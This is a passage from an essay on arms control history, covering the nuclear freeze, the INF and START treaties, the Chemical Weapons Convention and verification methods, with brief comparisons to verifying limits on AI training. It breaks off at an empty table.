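Randall Forsberg, a researcher who had worked at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, wanted to stop new kinds of weapons as well as increases in their number. In December 1979 she spoke to a meeting of American peace groups, some of which were campaigning for the United States to halt its nuclear programme alone. She urged them to demand a halt by both superpowers instead, because most Americans would support that (Wittner, *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*). Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" appeared in April 1980. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver them.

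Forsberg's proposal was much wider than SALT I, because it would have barred both sides from adding warheads to a missile or replacing it with a more accurate one. It was also short enough for a petition. Forsberg told Time, in *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, that the proposal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral" to get people involved.

The first vote on the freeze took place in western Massachusetts in November 1980. The freeze won in 59 of 62 towns, including many that chose Reagan for president on the same day. Reagan's arms build-up and his officials' talk of fighting a limited nuclear war then brought the campaign many more supporters. On 12 June 1982, close to a million people joined a rally in New York, although some estimates are nearer 750,000. That autumn ten states voted on the freeze, and only Arizona rejected it. The state and local ballots together covered about a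 third of the American electorate.

In five polls taken during 1983, an average of 72 percent of respondents supported a freeze and 20 percent opposed it. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* cites a March 1982 Newsweek poll in which 60 percent favoured a freeze but 43 percent had not heard of the movement. Ballot votes on a freeze also could not show what voters would accept if the Soviet Union turned out to be ahead or refused inspections.

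Congress was more closely divided. In August 1982 the House of Representatives voted 204 to 202 to replace a freeze resolution with one that backed Reagan's position. After Democrats gained seats in the November elections, the House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 to 149. By then its supporters had accepted many amendments, and *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (Cortright, 2022) calls the resulting wording muddled and contradictory. The resolution was not binding, and the Republican-controlled Senate rejected a similar one.

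### The administration's objections

Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, led a group from several departments and the CIA to campaign against the freeze movement. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped to start the movement, but the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said that the FBI and CIA had found no evidence of Soviet control. The more substantial objections concerned the military balance, the prospects for arms reductions, and verification.

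Reagan argued that the Soviet Union was ahead, so a freeze would leave the United States open to nuclear blackmail. *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, made this case in detail, counting three new or greatly improved strategic missiles deployed by the United States since 1971 and at least nineteen by the Soviet Union. The freeze campaign replied that the two forces were roughly equal overall, so a freeze would preserve parity.

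Both sides of the freeze debate could find numbers to support them. In January 1981 the Pentagon counted 9,000 American strategic warheads and 7,000 Soviet ones, and the Soviet total was growing by about 1,000 a year while the American total was flat. By that measure, a freeze would have preserved a shrinking American lead. But the Soviets had the advantage in large land-based missiles that could attack silos, and a freeze would have left those in place while stopping the American weapons meant to match them. Feiveson and von Hippel (1983), in *The Nuclear Freeze*, thought the United States should not try to match them. If it could also destroy missiles in their silos, Soviet leaders might decide to launch on warning of an attack alone, which would make accidental war more likely. This argument seems better than the claim of overall parity because it does not depend on who was ahead. However,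 it requires a government to tolerate its opponent's advantage in one class of weapon, which is politically difficult.

The argument that a freeze would hinder reductions followed from the first. If the Soviet Union had the better missiles, it would not give them up in exchange for weaker American ones, and a freeze would prevent the United States from building anything more valuable to trade. Supporters presented a freeze as a first step toward reductions. The resolution that Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced in March 1982 called for a freeze followed by major cuts, perhaps by a set percentage each year. An article in the Clinton St. Quarterly (1983) argued that a halt would also help negotiators, because talks would no longer fall behind the development of new weapons.

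SALT I gives the campaign's hopes only weak support. It too was meant as a temporary measure while the parties negotiated something better, but the next treaty took seven years and made no deep cuts. However, SALT I did not limit MIRVs, so negotiators faced the problem of new weapons overtaking the talks, which a complete freeze was supposed to prevent. The later treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles fits the administration's view more closely, since the Soviet Union agreed to it after the United States had deployed missiles of its own to give up.

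Senator Jackson and the Republican John Warner, who opposed an immediate freeze, proposed one that would begin only after both sides had come down to equal and much lower levels. This removed the complaint about locking in an advantage, but it let both countries continue building until they had agreed on the cuts.

The Heritage Foundation also thought that a freeze would be very difficult, if not impossible, to verify. Satellites could count new silos, but much of what the campaign wanted to stop took place inside factories. Forsberg answered in a *Scientific American* article, *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, that a complete ban would be easier to verify than a partial one. Any missile test violates a complete ban, whereas under a partial ban inspectors must work out whether each test is of a permitted kind. A freeze on production also avoids part of the completeness problem, because inspectors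 can look for new activity without knowing how many weapons already exist.

This works well for flight tests and less well for warheads. A closed production plant would be easy to recognise, but Forsberg would have let some plants operate under special safeguards to maintain ageing warheads. Inspectors would have to distinguish maintenance from production inside some of the most secret buildings in either country. She envisaged on-site inspections as well as satellite monitoring, but the Soviet Union had refused such inspections throughout SALT.

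### What the campaign changed

The superpowers did not freeze their arsenals in the 1980s. Soviet strategic warheads rose from about 7,500 at the end of 1980 to 11,500 at the end of 1989, by Norris and Cochran's count, and the American total peaked at around 13,600 in 1987. Reagan won 49 states in 1984 against a Democrat who had endorsed the freeze. The movement then lost much of its press coverage and its momentum.

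Wittner nonetheless considers the freeze campaign a success. In April 1982, shortly after the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The next year he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue he might propose abolishing all nuclear weapons. Wittner argues that protest pushed Reagan towards negotiation and that Western peace groups also influenced Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985. Cortright, who has made a similar argument in his own work, adds that freeze supporters put pressure on members of Congress, who then demanded progress in the arms talks.

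Other historians give the movement little credit. Paul Lettow, and Martin and Annelise Anderson, portray Reagan as having long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and needing no outside pressure. President George Bush credited the arms build-up instead. In remarks quoted in ZNetwork's *It was the summer*, he said that the Soviet Union could not keep up and that listening to the freeze campaigners would have prolonged the Cold War.

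White House papers show that the freeze campaign affected what Reagan said and how urgently his staff wanted to appear willing to negotiate. In an April 1982 memo that Maar found, the national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". Another aide suggested adopting the word "freeze" to win over part of the movement. The papers are much weaker evidence that the campaign caused the later treaties, which came after Gorbachev took power and the campaign had faded. Some of the pressure also came from abroad. Reagan's 1981 offer to cancel new missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own was aimed at European protesters. Wittner reports in a History News Network article that an American official said the idea came from their banners.

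Maar thinks the movement's success partly undermined it, because politicians borrowed its language and diluted its demand. In March 1983 Reagan also offered the public another answer to the nuclear threat when he proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against missiles. When he later embraced disarmament, people lost sight of the original aim of halting production, according to the Foreign Policy Association's *Reflections 30th Anniversary June 12 Peace Rally*. Campaigners had more success with a narrower demand. From 1985 they pressed Congress to stop funding nuclear tests, and after several years both houses voted to do so.

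## The INF and START treaties: eliminating and reducing nuclear missiles

In December 1987, when both superpowers' strategic arsenals were near their peak, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy an entire class of missile. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. (A cruise missile flies like a small pilotless aircraft.) Similar missiles on ships and aircraft stayed legal. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) followed in 1991 and New START in 2010. These two treaties reduced the number of long-range weapons but did not ban them, which made inspection harder.

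### From a ceiling of 300 to zero

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing older missiles aimed at Europe with the SS-20, which was mobile and accurate and carried three warheads. In 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe from the end of 1983, and in the meantime to seek an agreement limiting both sides' missiles.

According to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, Soviet negotiators first proposed capping each side at 300 missiles and aircraft, with British and French weapons counting towards the Western total. In November 1981 Reagan proposed eliminating both sides' intermediate-range missiles, two years before the United States had deployed any of its new ones. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, as the first new American missiles arrived. After talks resumed in 1985, the United States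 suggested a limit of 140 launchers each in Europe, and at Reykjavik in October 1986 the two leaders settled on 100 warheads each, all outside Europe. Gorbachev did not agree to eliminate the missiles worldwide until July 1987.

Because the INF Treaty set a limit of zero for both countries, its negotiators avoided a dispute over ratios like the one in 1922. The Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The Soviet Union could accept the unequal cuts because both countries ended with none, and because the American missiles threatened it more than its own threatened the United States. The American missiles could hit the western Soviet Union, while the SS-20 could reach no American state except Alaska.

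The politics were also unusually favourable. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on the military and accepted inspections on Soviet soil that earlier leaders had refused. Reagan had opposed SALT II, so few senators could call him soft on Moscow, and the Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. The Soviet Union had also tried to include the American warheads on 72 West German missiles in the treaty. West Germany removed this late obstacle by promising to scrap the missiles.

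### What the two countries destroyed

The INF Treaty took effect on 1 June 1988. It gave the United States and the Soviet Union 18 months to destroy missiles with ranges up to 1,000 kilometres and three years to destroy the rest, along with their launchers and support equipment. Crews burned, exploded or cut up most of the missiles, and each country could also dispose of up to 100 of the longer-range ones by launching them. The two countries finished in May 1991, having eliminated 2,692 missiles.

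Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their best ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, including 654 SS-20s and American Pershing IIs that had been in Europe for less than five years. The navies in 1922, by contrast, had mostly scrapped old and unfinished ships. The INF Treaty therefore rolled back capabilities as well as reducing numbers. It did not cover the warheads, which both countries could reconfigure for other weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

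### How inspectors confirmed it

Each government listed every missile, launcher and site it had on 1 November 1987, and updated the list every six months. The treaty also required each missile to be at a listed site or in transit between two of them, and limited each transit to 25 days. A missile anywhere else was a violation, even if it was on the list.

Inspectors then compared the lists with what they found on the ground. From 1 July 1988 the United States had 60 days to send ten-person teams to 130 Soviet sites, some in Czechoslovakia and East Germany. Soviet teams could visit 31 American sites in the United States and Western Europe. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan 1993), the official history of the American inspection agency, describes how escorts from the host country accompanied every team throughout. After these baseline inspections, teams watched crews destroy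 the missiles, confirmed that emptied bases had closed, and made short-notice visits to current and former sites. The two countries had the right to more than 340 inspections in the treaty's first full year. By comparison, inspectors made five in 1987 under a 1986 agreement on military exercises in Europe.

The most difficult site to monitor was a missile factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals. It had assembled SS-20s and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railway wagons. The treaty therefore let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the plant and watch its gates day and night, although they could not go inside. They could measure and X-ray any wagon big enough to hold a banned missile. An SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and an SS-25's was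 3.07, so the inspectors had to detect a difference of 20 centimetres in the images. Eight times a year they could also pick a missile and have its canister opened.

Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. The plant was still making other motors, and 400 to 500 vehicles passed through its fence each week. The inspectors could examine only those large enough to carry the longest part of a Pershing II.

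This method reduced the conflict between inspection and secrecy, because the teams checked what came out of a factory without seeing how its workers made it. But it was expensive, with early American estimates of up to 400 staff and more than $120 million a year.

### Why zero is easier to check than a limit

In 1989, a satellite picture of an SS-20 did not prove a violation, because the Soviet Union could still lawfully own some. By 1992 it could own none, so a single picture would have proved a violation without anyone having to count the missiles. The ban on production and flight tests also made cheating harder to hide, because there was no lawful factory line or test programme to disguise an unlawful one. Forsberg had made the same argument for a complete freeze.

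A limit takes more to verify than a ban, as the treaty's own interim stage shows. After 29 months, each country's deployed intermediate-range missiles could carry no more than 180 warheads. The treaty counted three warheads for every SS-20 and one for every American missile, so the limit allowed 60 SS-20s or 180 American missiles. Checking it required a complete count of the missiles and an agreed number of warheads for each type. The Reykjavik plan would have made these requirements permanent. Its limit of 100 warheads would have let the Soviet Union keep 33 SS-20s in Asia, and the crews and spare parts supporting those missiles could have made it easier to hide additional ones.

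Under a ban, a single sighting of a missile proves a violation only if the observer can tell that the missile is banned and whose it is. In March 1990 East Germany revealed that it owned SS-23s, a type banned by the INF Treaty, which the Soviet Union had supplied and not listed. Moscow replied that it had handed them over before signing the treaty, and East Germany was not a party to it. A missile hidden in a barn is also just as hard to find under a ban as under a limit of a thousand.

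Under a ban on AI training runs above a certain size, a single such run would prove a violation, just as a single banned missile did under the INF Treaty. But inspectors would find it harder to tell banned activity from permitted activity than they did at the Votkinsk missile plant, where they could check the size and shape of what left the factory. The same chips can train a model or run one for customers, and they look the same either way.

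### Checking a number above zero

START I limited intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles and bombers, and New START lowered the limits further.

| | INF Treaty | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 1987 | 1991 | 2010 |
| In force | 1988–2019 | 1994–2009 | 2011–2026 |
| Missiles and bombers allowed | None of the banned class | 1,600 | 700 deployed |
| Warheads allowed | None on the banned class | 6,000 | 1,550 deployed |
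| How warheads on missiles counted | By type, until all were gone | By type | By the number actually on each missile |
| Main yearly inspections | 20, falling to 10; none after May 2001 | 15 of declared data, 10 of warheads on missiles | 18 |

START I counted each missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads, and inspectors checked that individual missiles did not carry more. This was simple, but it overstated the force of a country that had removed some warheads from its missiles. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, which was more accurate but required more detailed declarations. It also gave every missile and bomber a unique identifying number, and the two governments told each other when one moved or changed status.

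At a missile base, the hosts gave the inspectors a list showing how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts opened its nose. Covers hid the design of the warheads but let the inspectors count them.

Such checks work by sampling, so they give probabilities where a ban gives proof. Suppose that one missile in ten secretly carries an extra warhead, and that inspectors open ten missiles a year, chosen at random. Their chance of finding at least one violation in a year is:

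1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65, or 65 percent

The chance of detecting widespread cheating rises to about 96 percent over three years, but a country that cheated on only one missile in a hundred would have a 74 percent chance of going undetected over the same period.

New START's totals also excluded warheads in storage, of which each country had well over a thousand, and counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. The reductions from the peaks of the 1980s were still large. Both countries announced they had met the 1,550 limit by 5 February 2018, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. But a country can return a stored warhead to a missile much faster than it can rebuild an SS-20, so this rollback was easier to reverse than the INF Treaty's.

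### Cheating at low numbers

A common argument against very deep cuts is that they make small violations dangerous. If two countries have 1,500 warheads each and one secretly keeps another 100, it has about 7 percent more than its rival. If they have only 100 each, the same violation gives it twice as many.

The effect is clearer in a simplified first strike. Suppose that every missile sits in a silo and carries one warhead, and that an attacker fires two warheads at each silo. If each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, a pair has a 96 percent chance. An attacker that fires everything gets these results:

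| Warheads declared by each country | Hidden by the attacker | Silos attacked | Missiles destroyed | Missiles the victim has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0 | 750 | 720 | 780 |
| 1,500 | 100 | 800 | 768 | 732 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 48 | 52 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 4 |

The hidden warheads destroy 48 more missiles at either level. The victim can still retaliate with 732 missiles if the arsenals are larger, but with only 4 if they are smaller. Even if nobody is cheating, a government that fears this result has a reason to hide some warheads, or to launch its missiles at the first warning of an attack.

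One reply is that the example leaves out submarines. If 50 of the victim's 100 warheads are at sea, where the attacker cannot find them, the attacker's hidden warheads make much less difference. The kind of weapon a country keeps therefore matters at least as much as the number, and a treaty could encourage both sides to keep weapons that are hard to destroy.

Another is that even four surviving missiles could destroy four cities, and the attacker in the example has nothing left to fire. Few leaders would accept that result, and none could be sure in advance that only four missiles would survive. Trump made a similar point to Fox News in November 2026, saying, "You only need about ten". But he called deep cuts hard to make, in remarks quoted in the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

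Defenders of deep cuts can also point out that a hidden warhead is of little use without a missile or aircraft to carry it, and those are harder to hide. They can add that inspections could become stricter as the numbers fall. These arguments are reasonable, but they make the last cuts depend on more openness than any nuclear power has yet accepted. Other countries' arsenals also matter more at low numbers, so Russia and the United States could hardly go down to 100 by themselves.

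On balance, the argument is strong against cuts to very low numbers and weak against a cut from several thousand warheads to 1,500. It also helps explain why the INF Treaty could safely set its limit at zero. If the Soviet Union had hidden 20 SS-20s with 60 warheads in 1989, they would have added only about half a percent to its 11,500 strategic warheads. The two countries could abolish one class of missile without much fear of cheating because they kept so many others.

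Numerical limits like those on warheads can't be applied directly to AI models, because weights are so easy to copy that a rule cutting the number of copies from 1,500 to 100 would achieve almost nothing. Chips are more like warheads, because the number of chips a violator had hidden would limit how much it could do with the model.

### The end of the INF Treaty

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile to a range beyond 500 kilometres. It later identified the missile as the 9M729, which Russia said could fly only 480 kilometres.

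A provision about testing made the accusation harder to prove. The treaty allowed long-range tests of a cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. American intelligence officials said Russia had tested the 9M729 to long range from a fixed launcher and then to a shorter range from a mobile one. Each test could look lawful by itself, but using the same missile for both violated the treaty. Officials kept most of their evidence secret, but the other NATO countries accepted the finding.

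Russia complained in return that launchers at an American missile defence site in Romania could also fire cruise missiles, which Washington denied. The United States had another reason to leave, because China had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles with the banned ranges. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, six months after the American notice of withdrawal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher in the same family as those in Romania, which gave the Russian complaint some support.

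Russia then promised not to be the first to deploy intermediate-range missiles. Nobody had the right to inspect, and the United States maintained that Russia had already broken the promise, according to Meduza's *Russia has abandoned its intermediate-range missile moratorium*. Russia dropped the promise in August 2025.

### The end of New START

New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two countries used in 2021. Finke surveyed several arms control and environmental treaties, including START, and found none that specifies what would show that its limits are no longer needed. A fixed end date is simple, but Finke warns that AI developers could spend the last part of a fixed-term agreement preparing for faster development afterwards.

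Verification under New START broke down well before the treaty's limits expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, arguing that Russia could not admit American inspectors while NATO countries sought its defeat in Ukraine. He still promised to respect the limits, The Republic reported. In September 2025 he offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty ended, without verification. Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. But the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American response, as Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. That day Trump called for a new and better treaty.

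Political support for reductions had been weakening for years. The Senate had approved New START by 71 votes to 26, a much narrower margin than the INF Treaty's, and the war in Ukraine later ended most official contact on the subject. China's growing arsenal also made a two-country treaty less attractive in Washington.

### What has replaced it

No treaty had replaced New START by early December 2026. The United States and Russia may have had an informal understanding for a time. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded just after the expiry, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. A few days later, Russia said it would observe the old limits as long as the United States did (Wolf, 2026, *Russia agrees to abide by expired New START nuclear arms limits*). There is little evidence that the United States made a matching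 commitment. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, writes in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that Trump turned down Putin's offer and that no negotiations are under way.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen. They promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds to say that formal talks would begin, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

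China has long refused to join the United States and Russia in reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. According to Trump, Chinese leaders have asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China stopped building. That would freeze the smaller arsenal while reducing a larger one, so it would avoid locking China into its present inferiority. Trump said this would be hard for him to do. But Xi's statement before the summit left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will talk, which may leave some room for negotiation.

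Russia and the United States could now add warheads quickly by taking them out of storage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* says both seem ready to deploy more. Kimball proposes that Russia, the United States, China, Britain and France freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to put more warheads on existing missiles and bombers, while Russia and the United States negotiate a successor to New START. The promise would close the gap that allowed the buildup of MIRVs after 1972. Satellites could check much of the freeze on missiles and bombers, but confirming the number of warheads would require inspectors to look inside missiles, which Russian and American teams have not done since 2020.

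## The Chemical Weapons Convention: destroying entire stockpiles

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, has produced the most complete rollback on record. It bans a whole kind of weapon in almost every country, whereas the INF Treaty eliminated one class of missile in two countries. The Convention's 193 members may not make, keep or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. Eight declared stocks: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States. According to OPCW (2023), inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes by 7 July 2023, when a plant in Kentucky destroyed the last declared American munition. More than nine-tenths of that had belonged to Russia and the United States.

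### Easy to witness, slow to do

Under the treaty rules in OPCW's *A. Declarations*, a country had to destroy 1 percent of its most dangerous weapons within three years, 20 percent within five, 45 percent within seven and all of them within ten, which for the original members meant April 2007. Because the percentages were the same for every country, the arsenals stayed in roughly the same proportion as they shrank, and no country had to disarm well ahead of the others.

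Witnessing the destruction was straightforward. Inspectors checked the contents of each depot against the declaration, including the number and type of shells, and attached seals that would show if anyone had removed something. They then watched the weapons being destroyed at the plants. Each government had to provide a plant's engineering drawings and operating manuals and describe the inspectors' living quarters. It could choose how to destroy its weapons as long as the result was essentially irreversible, but it could not dump them at sea, bury them or burn them in open pits.

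The work was slow because armies had packed explosives and poison together in these weapons with little thought to taking them apart. Congress ordered the destruction of the American stockpile in the 1980s, before there was a treaty, and set a deadline of 1994. The Army planned three large incinerators. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Final Push for U.S. Chemical Weapons Demilitarization* (2022), moving the weapons across the country was so unpopular that Congress banned it, and the Army had to build a plant at each of eight mainland depots and one on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific. Residents and environmental groups wanted the weapons gone, but they fought the incinerators in court because they feared the emissions. At several sites the Army switched to neutralising the poison with chemicals. *Chemical Weapons and Materiel* (1997), a report by Congress's audit office, the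 GAO, found that cost and timing depended largely on whether states and local communities accepted the disposal method.

The Pentagon initially expected to spend about $1.4 billion destroying the US chemical stockpile. The Army's estimate had reached $6.5 billion by April 1991, according to GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (1991), and $24 billion a decade later, according to GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2003). The Salt Lake Tribune (2023) put the final cost at close to $42 billion, or about $1.5 million per tonne destroyed. Inflation accounts for some of the increase.

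The treaty allowed one extension of the deadline, to no later than 29 April 2012. When the United States requested it, its ambassador admitted that it did not expect to meet the new date either. By the OPCW's count, at the end of 2011 the United States had destroyed 90 percent of its most dangerous weapons, Russia 60 percent and Libya 54 percent. Russia finished in September 2017, with American money and technical help. The United States did not finish destroying its remaining 10 percent until 2023.

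The law professor David Koplow argues in *Train Wreck* that the United States and Russia both violated the treaty by missing its destruction deadline, and the text plainly supports him. In December 2011 the other members voted to reaffirm the deadline without declaring anyone in breach, as Arms Control Association's *OPCW Prepares for More Libya Inspections* reports. That was probably sensible, because a late stockpile that is sealed and inspected does not pose the same threat as a hidden one. However, Russia and Iran used the American delay to question the United States' good faith.

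Support for the treaty survived 26 years of overruns partly because few armies still wanted the weapons. Congress had ordered the destruction of the American stockpile without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and it is very unlikely that Congress would have done this with nuclear missiles.

### What the inspectors were not shown

Even a tiny undeclared remainder can matter. One tonne equals 0.0025 percent of the stockpile Russia declared. As little as 100 milligrams of a nerve agent such as sarin can kill, so a tonne contains ten million lethal doses, though no weapon could deliver them that efficiently.

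In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW announced that Russia had finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone poisoned a former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal, and his daughter in England with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed by the Soviet Union. Britain and the United States blamed Russia, which denied it. The American government also says it cannot certify that Russia's declaration is complete. The poisoning does not settle whether Russia kept part of its old stockpile, because a laboratory could later have made the small amount needed.

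There is much less room for doubt in Syria. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. The next month Bashar al-Assad's government joined the convention under a plan negotiated by the United States and Russia. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Uzumcu (2024), who headed the OPCW at the time, recalls that more than thirty countries and the European Union paid into a fund for the operation. The declared chemicals left Syria in 2014, during a civil war, and specialists destroyed them abroad and on an American ship. Inspectors also confirmed that all 27 facilities had been destroyed.

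The attacks continued. Assad's forces used sarin against civilians in Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and a chlorine attack followed in Douma in 2018. Inspectors also found discrepancies in Syria's declaration. They had raised 26 issues since 2014 and resolved only 7 by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). In 2020 the OPCW's governing council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still had. Syria did nothing, and in 2021 the members suspended some of its rights, including its vote.

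The inspectors knew for a decade that something was missing, but they could not find it until the government changed. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities opened sites and archives. The OPCW now believes that more than 100 sites besides the 26 Assad declared may have been involved in the programme. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20. They had found traces of chemical agents in buried barrels and learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo. That month they also found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Flatoff (2026) reports in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta.

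In August 2026 Syria destroyed 42 of the bombs. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that this was the first destruction of declared Syrian chemical weapons the OPCW had verified since 2014. Syria destroyed a first chemical missile in November, according to *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026), an article from the Syrian state news agency.

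Abdulghany, in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud. The OPCW writes only of gaps, discrepancies and inconsistencies, but the hidden munitions and the later use of sarin are hard to explain innocently. The count may never be complete. After Assad fell, Israel bombed chemical weapons sites to keep their contents from extremists, and probably destroyed evidence too. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff's magazine that he does not believe a fully accurate declaration is possible.

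The 2014 operation partly succeeded. It removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from a government that had just used them on a city, and none of the later attacks killed as many people as the one on Ghouta. But although the world announced a success, Assad had kept enough to go on using chemical weapons.

### South Africa's uranium accounts

South Africa is the best example of a government helping inspectors check whether it had declared everything. It secretly built six nuclear bombs, and in 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered engineers to dismantle them. The country joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but de Klerk did not reveal the bombs until March 1993. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore never saw an assembled weapon. They had to work out whether South Africa had shown them all the highly enriched uranium it had ever made.

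They did this by reconstructing production. Natural uranium is about 0.711 percent uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. An enrichment plant concentrates the isotope in its product and leaves less of it in the waste. Since the plant can neither create nor destroy the isotope, the amounts must balance, and the product should weigh:

P = F × (f − t) / (p − t)

Here F is the weight of uranium fed in, and f, p and t are the fractions of uranium-235 in the feed, the product and the waste. For example, a plant that processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium into 90 percent enriched product, with 0.40 percent uranium-235 in its waste, should have made about 347 kilograms. If the waste really contained 0.38 percent, the plant would have made about 369 kilograms. An error of 0.02 percentage points could therefore hide 22 kilograms of product, nearly as much as the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb.

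The real calculation was much messier because the pilot plant at Valindaba had run, with interruptions, from the late 1970s until 1990. The inspectors' early balance showed an apparent discrepancy. They reviewed the plant's operating records, measured the waste and interviewed staff, and eventually concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced. This conclusion fell short of proof, but other governments accepted it, partly because South Africa let the inspectors go almost anywhere they asked.

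This method works only if production consumes something measurable. AI training uses chips and electricity, so inspectors might be able to reconstruct a developer's past training runs from its records, but they could not trace copies of a model's weights this way.

South Africa's rollback was also partial. The country kept the uranium from its bombs, under inspection, and later used some of it to make medical isotopes.

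### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, gave its members nine months to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use. It did not require them to declare what they had, and it set up no agency to check. A member that suspected another of a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

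The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on bad meat, and American officials suspected a leak but could not prove it. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

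The lack of inspections hurt stability as well as compliance. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections of American facilities in Maryland could have given them some reason to doubt that.

It is less certain that inspectors would have caught the Soviet Union. The tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a state can destroy its whole stock and regrow it from a small vial. Members negotiated for years over a verification protocol until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the checks would miss determined cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. The first objection has some force, but it holds inspections to a high standard. The Syrian inspections also failed for years to find hidden weapons, but they sustained and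 documented the suspicion that Syria had them.

### Knowledge and industry remain

Destroying a chemical stockpile does not remove the people who made it or the published chemistry they used. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with sarin it had made itself. Destruction does lengthen breakout time, which is how long a state would need to have usable weapons again. An army can use filled shells within hours, but if it has scrapped its shells and factories, it needs months or longer to rebuild, and somebody may notice.

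The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose rather than its ingredients, because ordinary industry depends on many of those ingredients. Chlorine, for example, purifies drinking water. Under the text published by the OPCW, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, medicine or protection against attack, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that use. This definition covers even poisons that nobody has invented yet. To make the rule checkable, the treaty also lists particular chemicals in three schedules, according to their toxicity, their history in warfare and their commercial use.

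| Group | Example | Main control |
|---|---|---|
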